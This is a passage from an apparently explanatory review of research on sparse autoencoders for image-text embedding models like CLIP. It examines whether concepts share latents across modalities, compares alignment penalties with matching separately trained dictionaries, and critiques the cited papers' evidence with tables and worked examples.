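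To test the result, Kaushik and colleagues used zero-shot classification, in which the class names serve as captions. The predicted class is the one whose latents are most similar to the image's. They also trained dictionaries on CLAP, an audio-text counterpart of CLIP, using music and its descriptions. The scores below are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives the mean reciprocal rank of the correct recording:

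| Task | Ordinary TopK SAE | With penalty | With penalty and masking | Original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.373 | 0.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.418 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.687 |
| Music genres | 0.376 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| Instruments | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| Text-to-music retrieval | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

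These results use single-source encoding, so a shared selection of latents can't inflate them as it could SPARC's Jaccard scores. The penalty must therefore have made the two encodings more alike, even on new inputs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, the penalty recovers about 70% of the accuracy lost by the ordinary SAE, but on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, only 18%. This may be because the shared latents capture broad categories much better than fine distinctions.

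Dictionary size and the number of active latents matter as much as the penalty. An ordinary SAE with 2,048 latents, 64 of them active, scored 0.357 on ImageNet, slightly more than the penalised SAE without masking, which had 8,192 latents and 32 active. The ordinary SAE's accuracy fell to 0.304 when its dictionary grew to 8,192 latents with 64 still active. This makes sense, since a larger dictionary has more room for separate image and text versions of a concept.

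The penalised SAE also subtracts a separate learned offset from each modality, whereas the formula for the ordinary SAE has a single offset for both. Separate offsets can remove the constant part of the modality gap before encoding. Kaushik and colleagues don't test this change on its own, so some of the improvement they attribute to the penalty may come from the offsets.

### Counting bimodal latents

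The group-sparse dictionaries have many more latents that fire for both modalities. On SigLIP 2, the number rose from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288. But this increase did little to make images and class names easier to match. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 0.451 to 0.481, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 0.918 to 0.906.

This count is lenient, because a latent counts as bimodal if it fires on at least one image and at least one caption among 10,000 validation pairs. By this standard, 65% of the latents in an ordinary SAE trained on CLIP's COCO vectors are bimodal. This is consistent with the strong split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found, because a latent that fires on a thousand captions and one image would be bimodal here but still have a modality score near 0.

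Kaushik and colleagues therefore also check whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. To compute their multimodal monosemanticity score, they use a different CLIP model to measure the similarity between every image and every caption that activate the latent. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of the image's and caption's activations. Suppose a latent fires on one caption, on a dog photograph at strength 2, and on a car photograph at strength 1. If the photographs' similarities to the caption are 0.25 and 0.10, the score is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.10)/3, or 0.20. A latent that doesn't fire on both images and captions scores 0.

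The penalised dictionaries have a much larger proportion of latents with high scores, and masking raises that proportion further. This is better evidence than the counts, since the similarities come from another model. But a latent can rise above 0 just by starting to fire on unrelated captions, if unrelated images and captions have a positive average similarity. Kaushik and colleagues make a more informative comparison with the scores of the original CLIP coordinates, and many of the new latents beat this baseline.

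They also show that a latent can affect a cross-modal task. They increased the activation of a CLAP latent for violins in the encoding of "A peaceful song" and searched for matching music. The top result changed from a recording with no violin to one with a violin in the background and, after a larger increase, to one where the violin is the main instrument. However, they had labelled the latent by finding the word whose CLAP vector was closest to its decoder direction. Adding a direction close to the vector for "violin" should move the results towards violin music whether or not recordings of violins activate the latent.

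### Does a better dictionary always exist?

Kaushik and colleagues also argue mathematically that the split is avoidable. They consider n image-caption pairs in which the dot product of each image vector with its caption vector is above some positive constant. They assume that a dictionary of p latents reconstructs all these vectors exactly, using at most K latents for each, all with non-negative values, and that no image shares an active latent with any caption. They prove that a dictionary of p + n latents can then give every matched pair a shared active latent while using at most K + 1 latents per vector.

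To illustrate the proof in two dimensions, let the image vector be (2, 0) and the caption vector be (1.2, 1.6). The split dictionary has an image direction (1, 0) and a text direction (0.6, 0.8), each used at strength 2. The two directions have a positive cosine similarity of 0.6, so part of the text direction lies along the image direction. The proof adds a third direction, (0, 1), for the rest. The caption can now use the image latent at strength 1.2 and the new latent at strength 1.6, so the pair shares a latent and both reconstructions are still exact.

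The proof repeats this step for each pair that still has no latent in common, adding one latent each time, so it is not surprising that every pair can end up sharing one. In the worst case, the CC3M collection used in the CLIP experiment would need about three million extra latents, compared with 8,192 in the trained dictionary.

The proof also doesn't depend on what the latents mean. It needs an image direction and a text direction with a positive cosine similarity, but the image direction could stand for grass and the text direction for dogs. The proof would still work if we shuffled the captions, as long as each image had a sufficiently positive dot product with its new caption. The theorem therefore shows that exact sparse reconstruction doesn't force a complete split, but it isn't evidence that images and captions share concepts.

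### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, begin with an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, and assume that a truly shared concept has the same energy in images as in text:

E[zₖ²] over images = E[zₖ²] over captions.

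They call this the Iso-Energy assumption, and it is a strong one because captions are incomplete. If grass appears in 20% of photographs but only 2% of captions mention it, an accurate grass latent that fires at the same strength in both will have ten times as much energy in images. Equal energy also doesn't guarantee a shared concept. A latent that fires at strength 2 on 1% of photographs and on the captions of a different 1% satisfies the assumption but never fires on both a photograph and its caption.

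The loss rewards something more specific than equal energy. For a batch of b matched pairs, it is

L = (reconstruction error) − (β/b) Σₙ cos(zₙ, wₙ),

where zₙ and wₙ are the latents for the nth image and its caption. It therefore asks each image to have a similar encoding to its own caption. If all the pairs had identical encodings, every latent would have equal energy in the two modalities, so the loss is consistent with the assumption. But an easy way to raise the cosine similarity is to have a latent that is always on. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that this happened when β was above 0.001, while values below 0.0001 had almost no effect. They chose the largest β that reduced the explained variance by less than 0.05, which came to about 0.0001.

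Their SAE uses matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best fits the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. With decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, 5) first activates the second latent at 5. This leaves (1, 0), which activates the first latent at 1. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that matching pursuit helps reduce the split even without a penalty. On their account, the early steps remove modality-specific content and the later ones reach concepts that images and captions share.

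### The synthetic test

An alignment penalty could make the dictionary merge separate concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this with artificial image and text vectors whose true directions they knew. They adjusted the vectors to have similarities like those in CLIP. In one condition, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. In the other, the cosine similarity was only 0.1 above the average for a matched pair of vectors, so the correct dictionary had separate image and text directions.

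One metric was the distance between the learned and true decoder directions, where lower is better. Another was the cosine similarity between each learned latent's activations and those of its matched true latent over many inputs, where higher is better.

| True directions | SAE | Distance from true directions | Match of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different in images and text | Without penalty | 0.197 | 0.83 |
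| Different in images and text | With penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Nearly identical | Without penalty | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Nearly identical | With penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |

The lower half of the table shows that an ordinary SAE can split concepts that have a single direction. This supports the idea that a split dictionary is weak evidence about whether the model itself separates images from text. The penalty helps a good deal here, but a match of 0.52 is still far from full recovery.

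Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude from the upper half that the penalty doesn't create false bimodal latents, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They tested only one cosine similarity below 0.999, and the risk of merging should be greatest when two directions are close but distinct, for example at 0.8 or 0.9. The scores are also averages over the whole dictionary, which could hide a few false bimodal latents. Counting those latents directly would have been a better test.

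The penalty's weight also matters. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified SAE that both the group-sparse and Iso-Energy penalties merge distinct image and text directions once the weight, λ or β, passes a critical value.

The two sides of each artificial pair always contain the same concepts, even where the directions differ. So the test leaves out different concepts that tend to occur together, like cows and grass, which a penalty on paired data could most easily merge.

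### What the penalty changed in six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues next trained their SAE on a million image-caption pairs from LAION, a dataset collected from the web, with and without the penalty. They used six models, including two sizes each of CLIP and its open reproduction OpenCLIP. They computed the modality score from energy and called a latent bimodal if it scored between 0.05 and 0.95. This range is generous, since a bimodal latent can have up to 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other.

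Their main measure, the alignment ratio, is the total Bridge Score of all pairs of latents that include at least one bimodal latent, divided by the total for pairs that include none. A ratio of 1 means half of the similarity between images and their captions involves bimodal latents.

| Model | Ratio without penalty | Ratio with penalty | Increase | Share involving bimodal latents, with penalty |
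|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.327 | 4.232 | 12.9 times | 81% |
| CLIP-L | 1.566 | 4.086 | 2.6 times | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 4.072 | 16.02 | 3.9 times | 94% |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.737 | 16.58 | 1.9 times | 94% |
| SigLIP | 1.370 | 2.182 | 1.6 times | 69% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.713 | 1.475 | 2.1 times | 60% |

Only the smaller CLIP model shows an increase of more than an order of magnitude, although the paper's text describes one across models. The other five ratios rise by factors of 1.6 to 3.9. In SigLIP 2, about 40% of the similarity still comes from pairs of single-modality latents, even though the abstract attributes the "entire" alignment signal to bimodal latents.

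Even the increase for CLIP depends on an unusually low starting point. In the appendix, an ordinary TopK SAE has an alignment ratio of 1.98 on the same model, six times that of the unpenalised matching-pursuit SAE. The penalised SAE's ratio is only about twice that of the TopK SAE. With a dictionary eight times larger and 50 active latents instead of 20, an unpenalised BatchTopK SAE reaches 2.71 and the penalised SAE 2.69, though the penalised SAE reconstructs CLIP's vectors better, with an R² of 0.92 against 0.84.

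These results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that matching pursuit alone reduces the split. On CLIP, matching pursuit has the lowest alignment ratio of the five unpenalised methods at both dictionary sizes.

The method itself partly accounts for the higher ratio. When an image and its caption activate the same latent, the product of the two activations contributes directly to that latent's Bridge Score with itself. The penalty rewards the same products, after adjusting for the overall size of each encoding. The increase confirms that training achieved its objective, but we need other measurements to know whether the bimodal latents correspond to anything important in the model.

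### Removing the single-modality latents

A better test is to delete all the single-modality latents, reconstruct the vectors from the bimodal ones alone, and see whether images can still find their captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured recall among 256 candidates. The table gives the loss in recall, so a negative value is an improvement:

| Model | LAION, without penalty | LAION, with penalty | COCO, with penalty |
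|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| CLIP-L | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.007 | −0.006 | 0.036 |

The column without the penalty best shows whether the sharing exists without it. In five of the six models, removing all the single-modality latents from an unpenalised dictionary lowers its recall by less than 0.04. The bimodal latents already contain most of the information this task needs, even though no training term encouraged this. CLIP is the exception, but even there an ordinary TopK SAE loses only 0.05.

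The task is fairly easy because a search among 256 candidates rarely requires fine distinctions. With the penalty, losses are larger on COCO than on LAION for every model except CLIP, which has similar losses on both. The removal therefore does some harm, although zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet hardly changes.

Removing these latents also closes much of the modality gap. For CLIP, the distance between the average image and the average caption falls from 0.72 to 0.04. Subtracting each modality's average also closes this distance, and slightly improves recall on LAION, from 0.882 to 0.898. But after this subtraction, a classifier based on distances to nearby images can still tell captions from images 99% of the time, compared with 63% after removing the single-modality latents (chance is 50%). So these latents contain more than a constant offset. For example, some respond to badly cropped pictures,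 and others to news text or lists of names.

The most energetic single-modality latents behave like an offset. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the text latents among them have nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96, and never fire together. Half of all inputs are captions, and these latents together fire on 46% of all inputs, so nearly every caption activates one of them. Because their directions are so similar, which one fires makes little difference to the reconstruction.

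### Editing an image with words

Dhimoïla and colleagues also tried vector arithmetic on FashionIQ, a dataset where each example has a source photograph, a target photograph and a description of the difference, such as "is not red but blue". Adding the description's vector to the source image's vector should give a vector close to the target image's. Their version adds only the description's bimodal latents.

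Retrieval improves in all six models, but only by 0.002 to 0.018. There is a larger change in how much the edited vectors resemble those of real images. With ordinary addition, a classifier distinguishes the two with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.99. With only the bimodal latents, this falls to between 0.61 and 0.77. (For CLIP, the main text gives 0.77 and the appendix 0.63.)

Part of this improvement would probably occur without a special dictionary. The description's single-modality latents include the text offset, and adding that offset to an image moves the result away from other images. Subtracting the average caption first would be a good comparison. Adding fewer latents can also leave the result closer to the source image, which is a real image vector. But because retrieval doesn't get worse, the bimodal latents must keep most of the useful part of the description.

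### Linked pairs or bimodal latents?

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the joint space as mostly single-modality latents with links between them. Dhimoïla and colleagues explicitly disagree, and describe a set of bimodal latents that connects images with text, alongside single-modality latents that mostly don't. Both descriptions can fit the same vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the image (2, 0) and the caption (1.2, 1.6) have a dot product of 2.4. In the split dictionary, all of it comes from the link between the image latent and the text latent (2 × 2 × 0.6), while in the dictionary with the extra direction, it all comes from the one latent that the image and caption share (2 × 1.2). The similarity was already in the model, and the dictionary only determines which latents account for it.

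The removal experiment favours the bimodal account for most of the six models, because it works without the penalty. The near-duplicate offset latents also help explain why Papadimitriou and colleagues found so little bimodal activation. If a few latents that mark the modality fire strongly on almost every input, they will dominate any average weighted by activation, even if many weaker latents are bimodal. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) provides some further support. The model itself has sparse features from the start of its contrastive training, and most of them respond to matching words and pictures, although the match can be loose. For example, a feature for Britain responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but in text it responds mainly to the names of cities.

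It is less clear that the penalty finds the right bimodal latents. Many different dictionaries can explain the same data, and Dhimoïla and colleagues introduced Iso-Energy partly to get more consistent ones. The penalty makes images and captions share more latents, but in their own comparison on CLIP, it also made dictionaries from different seeds less alike. The average distance between them rose from 0.15 to 0.22, and from 0.26 to 0.32 with the larger dictionary.

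The opposite removal experiment, deleting the bimodal latents from an unpenalised dictionary, would test the linked-pairs account more directly. If the remaining latents could still match images to their captions, the links between single-modality latents would be enough to connect the two modalities. If recall collapsed, those links would mostly reflect similarities that don't help to identify the right caption.

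## What is lost when an image direction and a text direction share one latent?

When an alignment penalty works, a single latent fires for dogs in both photographs and captions, with one decoder direction for both. This loses nothing if the model uses the same direction for dogs in both modalities. Lee and colleagues tested four image-text models and found that the directions usually differ, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. They argue that the penalties distort the directions they merge, and that it is better to train separate dictionaries and match their latents afterwards.

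### One code, two sets of directions

Lee and colleagues start from a simple model of a joint space. Each concept i has a direction φᵢ for images and a direction ψᵢ for text, both of length 1. A photograph and its caption have the same sparse code z but use different directions:

x = Σᵢ zᵢφᵢ for the image, and y = Σᵢ zᵢψᵢ for the caption.

A concept is heterogeneous if φᵢ and ψᵢ are not identical. The common code is a strong assumption, since captions are incomplete.

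Contrastive training only has to make a photograph more similar to its own caption than to other captions, so the image and text directions for a concept don't have to be equal. Suppose the image and text directions for dogs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the image direction for dogs is perpendicular to the text direction for cars. A dog photograph then has a similarity of 0.5 with "dog" and 0 with "car", so it is still matched to the right caption.

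Lee and colleagues suggest that training may also leave rare concepts less aligned than others. In the model, the average similarity of matched pairs is roughly Σᵢ (φᵢ · ψᵢ) E[zᵢ²], so aligning a concept that is often or strongly active raises the average more than aligning a rare one.

### Measuring the angle

The true directions are unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimated them with SAEs. For each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, they trained one SAE on COCO image vectors and another on the caption vectors. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with 8 active at a time. For every combination of an image latent and a text latent, they computed the correlation between the two latents' activations over matched images and captions, and the cosine distance between their decoder directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

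Pairs of latents with a higher correlation tend to have closer directions, but even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the distances cluster around a positive value rather than zero. This holds in all four models and in their larger versions. In CLIP, for example, an image latent and a text latent for baseball have a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

Two latents can correlate highly without meaning the same thing, as surfboards in pictures do with surfing in captions. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test using human labels for 65 COCO object categories, each with at least 50 images and 50 captions. For each category, they picked the image latent that best distinguishes pictures containing the object from other pictures, and separately the text latent that best distinguishes captions mentioning it from other captions. The mean cosine distance between the two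 directions was 0.511, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.489.

The two dictionaries' directions for the same object are far from identical, but they are much more similar than random directions, which nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero in a 512-dimensional space such as CLIP's. Nothing in the dictionaries' training rewarded this similarity.

### How much of the distance is noise?

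Two SAEs trained on the same vectors also disagree to some extent, and this could account for part of the distance. To measure it, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds for each modality and compared latents whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6:

| SAEs compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image with image | 0.168 |
| Text with text | 0.170 |
| Image with text | 0.560 |

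The noise is too small to explain the whole distance across modalities. A rough correction assumes that each SAE estimates the true direction with an independent random error. If every estimate has a cosine similarity of c with the true direction, two estimates of the same direction have a similarity of about c². Here c² is 0.83, so noise would multiply the true similarity between image and text directions by 0.83. The measured similarity of 0.44 then corresponds to a true similarity of about 0.53, and the distance falls from 0.56 to 0.47.

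However, the distance is much smaller for the most reproducible latents. When Lee and colleagues kept only pairs in which both latents ranked in the top 10% for stability across seeds, the mean distance fell to about 0.34, and for the top 5% it fell to about 0.27. Little of the remaining distance can be noise, because these latents' directions change least between runs. So the image and text directions do differ, but a distance of 0.5 overstates the difference for the concepts that SAEs identify most reliably. If stable latents also fire more often, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, this would fit the idea that training aligns common concepts best.

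Some of the distance may also come from comparing slightly different concepts. The image latent that best detects dogs could respond mainly to dogs indoors, while the text latent responds to any mention of a pet. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that a latent can correlate with a labelled attribute because of the background or other things that tend to appear with the attribute. They test for this with pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a striped belly, and check whether the matched latents switch on or off. A similar test on both pictures and captions would help to separate a difference in direction from a difference in meaning.

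### Does the modality gap imply different directions?

Lee and colleagues also prove that heterogeneity is unavoidable. If every concept had the same direction in both modalities, a photograph and its caption would have identical vectors, because their codes are identical. Matched pairs in real models have an average cosine similarity below 1, so at least one concept must have two directions.

The proof is correct within the model, but the model leaves out other causes of the gap. If a caption doesn't mention the grass in a photograph, the caption and photograph have different codes and therefore different vectors, even if every direction is the same. A constant offset between the modalities would also separate the vectors. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes CLIP with such an offset, representing a dog caption as μ_text + v and a dog photograph as μ_image + v. The concept vector v is the same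 in both, so the whole gap comes from the difference between the two constants.

An earlier method, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), also treats CLIP's modalities as aligned after subtracting each one's mean. Its evidence is that the average cosine similarity then becomes zero within images, within text and between the two. This is weak evidence about individual concepts, because centred vectors sum to zero, so their average dot product over all combinations is zero whatever directions the concepts have.

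Comparing differences is more informative because constants cancel out. Subtracting the vector of a cat photograph from that of a dog photograph removes μ_image, and doing the same with two captions removes μ_text. If concepts had the same directions in both modalities, the two differences should be parallel. *AIR* (2025) finds that in CLIP and SigLIP they are misaligned, though less so for concepts that are close to each other. This test uses no SAE, so dictionary noise can't explain the result, but details missing from the captions could explain part of it.

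### Why reconstruction alone splits a concept

If image and text directions differ, the modality split follows from the reconstruction objective alone. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and activates one latent at a time. They also assume concepts are so rare that an input seldom contains more than one, so nearly every vector is a multiple of one concept's direction.

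With n concepts there are up to 2n directions, one for images and one for text per concept. If the SAE has at least 2n latents, the reconstruction error is at or very close to its minimum when each direction has its own latent. The image and text directions for dogs therefore get separate latents, however closely related they are.

If there are fewer than 2n latents, some directions have to share. When two equally strong directions with cosine similarity ρ share a latent, the smallest possible combined error is 1 − ρ. Merging the most similar directions therefore adds the least error, whatever they mean. Suppose the image direction for dogs has a similarity of 0.49 with the text direction for dogs and 0.7 with the image direction for wolves. Merging the two dog directions adds an error of 0.51, while merging the image directions for dogs and wolves adds only 0.3. An SAE that is one latent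 short would merge the two image directions and keep the image and text directions for dogs in separate latents.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of sharing latents on artificial vectors with 1,024 concepts common to both modalities, 512 only in images and 512 only in text. They compared one SAE of 8,192 latents with two separate SAEs of 4,096 each. When the image and text directions for a shared concept were close but not identical, the single SAE often merged them and recovered them less accurately than the separate SAEs did. When the directions were identical, the single SAE did better.

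The merging is surprising because the theory predicts a split when there are enough latents, and this experiment has 8,192 latents for 3,072 directions. Lee and colleagues note that latents that never fire reduce an SAE's effective size. Training may also have failed to find the best solution.

### When a penalty merges the two directions

An alignment penalty changes which solution is best. Lee and colleagues analyse the Iso-Energy penalty for one concept whose image and text directions have a cosine similarity ρ between 0 and 1. Their simplified penalty subtracts λ times the product of the image and text activations, summed over latents. Every term scales in the same way with the concept's strength, so we can set that strength to 1 and compare two solutions.

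In the split solution, one latent has direction φ and another has direction ψ. Both reconstructions are perfect, and no latent is active for both inputs, so the loss is 0.

In the merged solution, both inputs use one latent with direction w. Its activations are a = w · φ and b = w · ψ, which leave errors of 1 − a² and 1 − b². The loss is

2 − a² − b² − λab.

The best w lies halfway between φ and ψ, where a² = b² = (1 + ρ)/2. Substituting this gives

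(1 − ρ) − λ(1 + ρ)/2.

The merged solution wins when this is below 0, which happens when λ exceeds

λ* = 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

For the average COCO category, ρ is 0.489 and λ* is 1.022/1.489, or about 0.69. The merged direction has a cosine similarity of a = √(1.489/2), or about 0.86, with each original direction. The reconstruction therefore loses 1 − a², or about 26%, of each vector's energy (its squared length).

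The group-sparse penalty also has a threshold for merging, but it has a second one at which the latent switches off. The split solution has a penalty of 2λ. The merged solution has an error of 1 − ρ and a penalty of λ√(1 + ρ). If no latent fires at all, the penalty is 0 and the error is 2. Comparing the three gives

λ* = (1 − ρ)/(2 − √(1 + ρ)) for merging, and λ** = √(1 + ρ) for switching off.

If the concept's strength varies, both thresholds are multiplied by E[z²]/E[z]. With a strength of 1, the formulas give these values:

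| Cosine similarity ρ | Iso-Energy merges above | Group-sparse merges above | Group-sparse switches off above | Energy lost by merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 40% |
| 0.489 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 26% |
| 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 5% |

The third row corresponds to the most stable latents, whose mean distance was about 0.27. An Iso-Energy weight of 0.5 would merge these with a modest loss and leave the average category split. In the artificial data, raising the Iso-Energy weight improved alignment but worsened recovery of the true directions. Raising the group-sparse weight far enough made both worse, as the second threshold predicts.

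The derivation does not require φ and ψ to mean the same thing. Its formulas would also apply to an image direction for cows and a text direction for grass if the two always occurred together and had a positive cosine similarity.

The 26% loss assumes that only one latent can be active per input. With two, an SAE could reconstruct both directions exactly by combining the halfway direction with a latent that supplies the rest of φ for images, or with a different latent that supplies the rest of ψ for captions. In a real SAE, merging can therefore use up one more of the limited number of active latents for each input instead of losing a quarter of the energy.

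The thresholds also can't be compared directly with the weights used in practice. Dhimoïla and colleagues use a weight of about 0.0001, but they reward the cosine similarity of two whole codes, not the raw product of activations. Averaging the error over 512 coordinates instead of summing it would also divide the threshold by 512.

Kaushik and colleagues use a loss closer to the one in the proof, which allows a rough estimate. Each of their vectors has length 1 and uses 32 latents. If those latents were equally strong and perpendicular, each would have an activation of 1/√32, or about 0.18. The merging threshold for the average category would be 0.66 × 0.18, or about 0.12, which is more than twice their penalty weight of 0.05. At that weight, only directions with a cosine similarity above about 0.8 would merge. This estimate applies a one-concept formula far beyond the case it covers, but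 it suggests that the penalty may leave many concepts split.

### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues instead propose matching the latents after training. They train one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, with no loss term connecting them. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair image latents with text latents, based on the correlations between their activations on the paired training data. Finally, they renumber the text latents so that each pair shares a number, which leaves every decoder direction unchanged.

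They compared the methods on CLIP, training on 2.82 million image-caption pairs from CC3M. The two separate SAEs together had as many parameters as the single SAE, and 32 latents were active in each case. Recall@1 and accuracy are percentages:

| Method | COCO reconstruction error | COCO image to text, Recall@1 | COCO text to image, Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
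| With Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching more than doubles the best result of the other methods on COCO and has the lowest reconstruction error. The group-sparse penalty raises the error by about 17%, which is not negligible but is much less than the one-latent theory might suggest. On ImageNet, using the penalty gives slightly higher accuracy than matching.

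The comparison tests the two penalties on an ordinary TopK SAE, so it omits the matching-pursuit SAE that Dhimoïla and colleagues used with their penalty. It apparently also omits the random masking that improved most of Kaushik and colleagues' results.

The advantage of matching also depends on the setting. In the next table, "best single SAE" means the best of the plain, Iso-Energy and group-sparse versions:

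| Model and active latents | COCO image to text, matched | COCO, best single SAE | ImageNet, matched | ImageNet, best single SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16 | 13.3 | 5.1 | 22.9 | 20.3 |
| CLIP, 32 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| CLIP, 64 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 19.3 | 33.0 |
| CLIP-L, 32 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 35.9 | 45.0 |
| OpenCLIP, 32 | 21.0 | 10.1 | 29.2 | 34.3 |
| OpenCLIP-L, 32 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 42.4 | 53.9 |

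On COCO, matching's lead nearly disappears for the larger OpenCLIP model, and with 64 active latents the group-sparse penalty is slightly ahead. On ImageNet, matching loses in five of the six settings, and for OpenCLIP-L it also loses to the plain single SAE, which scores 50.9. This is possibly because matching relies entirely on which latents fire together in the training pairs, and many of ImageNet's thousand classes are rare in captions. A single encoding map can also use the similarity between the image and text directions, which doesn't depend on the pair appearing in the training data.

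Another experiment tests individual latents. For each of 80 COCO categories, Lee and colleagues used captions to choose a text latent, looked up its image partner, and added that partner's decoder direction to 100 images without the object. They then searched for the most similar images. Matching was better than the penalties at retrieving images that contained the object. The label comes from captions and the added direction from the image SAE, so the search should succeed only if the text and image latents are matched at least roughly correctly.

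### Can matching create correspondences too?

Matching can't create latents, because both SAEs have already been trained. Each SAE processes only one modality, so it can't learn a latent just because it helps to predict the other modality. This gives matching a clear advantage over joint training for finding out what the two halves of a model have in common.

But matching can still create false pairs. The Hungarian algorithm gives each active latent a partner whenever one is available, even if no text latent has the same meaning. It also maximises the total correlation, which may require giving up a good pair. Suppose two image latents and two text latents have these correlations:

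| | Text latent for "dog" | Text latent for "puppy" |
|---|---|---|
| Image latent for adult dogs | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Image latent for puppies | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The sensible pairing totals 0.8 and the crossed pairing totals 1.2, so the algorithm matches pictures of adult dogs with the word "puppy".

With millions of training pairs, chance correlations are tiny, so things that regularly occur together are a bigger problem. Pairing an image latent for cows with a text latent for grass would raise recall on COCO, because cows tend to stand on grass there too. A recall of 16% is good evidence that the matched codes share information, but not that each matched pair means the same thing. The score of zero without matching only confirms that the original numbering was arbitrary.

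A comparison of matching methods also suggests that many image latents relate to several text latents at once. In a single run, the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one, scored 18.7 on image-to-text retrieval. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which rotates one set of codes onto the other and so can mix many latents together, had the best score, 25.5.

The human labels give more direct evidence. For the same 65 COCO categories, Lee and colleagues checked whether the best image latent and the best text latent were partners. With matching, they were partners for 29 categories, compared with 16 for the single SAE, 18 with the Iso-Energy penalty and 5 with the group-sparse penalty. The matching used CC3M pairs and no labels, and random pairing of thousands of latents would almost never get even one category right. Many of the pairs are therefore real, but the method missed more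 than half of the categories.

The group-sparse result is odd because that dictionary had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the main comparison. Its codes for images and class names must be similar overall, even though the latents most specific to a category usually differ. The penalty's usual weight is too low to merge the average category, according to the rough estimate above. That would help explain why these latents differ, but not why the dictionary did worse than an SAE with no penalty.

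Dictionary size can also inflate matching scores. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries match human labels better partly because they contain more candidates. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE. The same correction would make the retrieval results easier to interpret.

### A shared concept without a shared direction

The measurements are evidence against CLIP having a single direction for dogs in both pictures and captions. A concept could still be shared in the sense of being active for the same inputs, as every concept is in Lee and colleagues' model.

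*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes a similar description for models trained separately, in which the input determines which attributes are active and each model has its own directions and strengths for them. The paper finds that codes from separately trained SAEs often agree across modalities more than the original vectors do. Its measures compare how similar the inputs are to one another within each model. This doesn't require pairing latents, so false matches can't inflate the result.

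In a penalised dictionary, a bimodal latent can therefore represent a concept that images and text really share, yet have a direction that neither modality uses. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which concepts an image and its caption have in common, but the image direction would be better than the shared one for editing image vectors.

Differences between image and text directions may also matter less in models that process both modalities in the same layers. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) studies UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, and applies steering vectors found in one modality to the other without changing them. A formality vector built from pairs of texts and a motion blur vector built from sharp and blurred versions of an image both worked in both modalities. This transfer doesn't require identical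 directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.489, moving one unit along the first also moves the activations 0.489 units along the second, so a larger step could produce the effect in both.

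## Can one dictionary cover both images and words inside a multimodal language model?

CLIP produces one vector per image and one per caption, so comparing an image with its caption through a shared dictionary involves only two vectors. In a multimodal language model such as LLaVA, a photograph becomes hundreds of vectors, one per patch, which a small network called a projector converts into image tokens. An SAE trained at a layer of the language model can take both image tokens and words as input, because they share one activation space.

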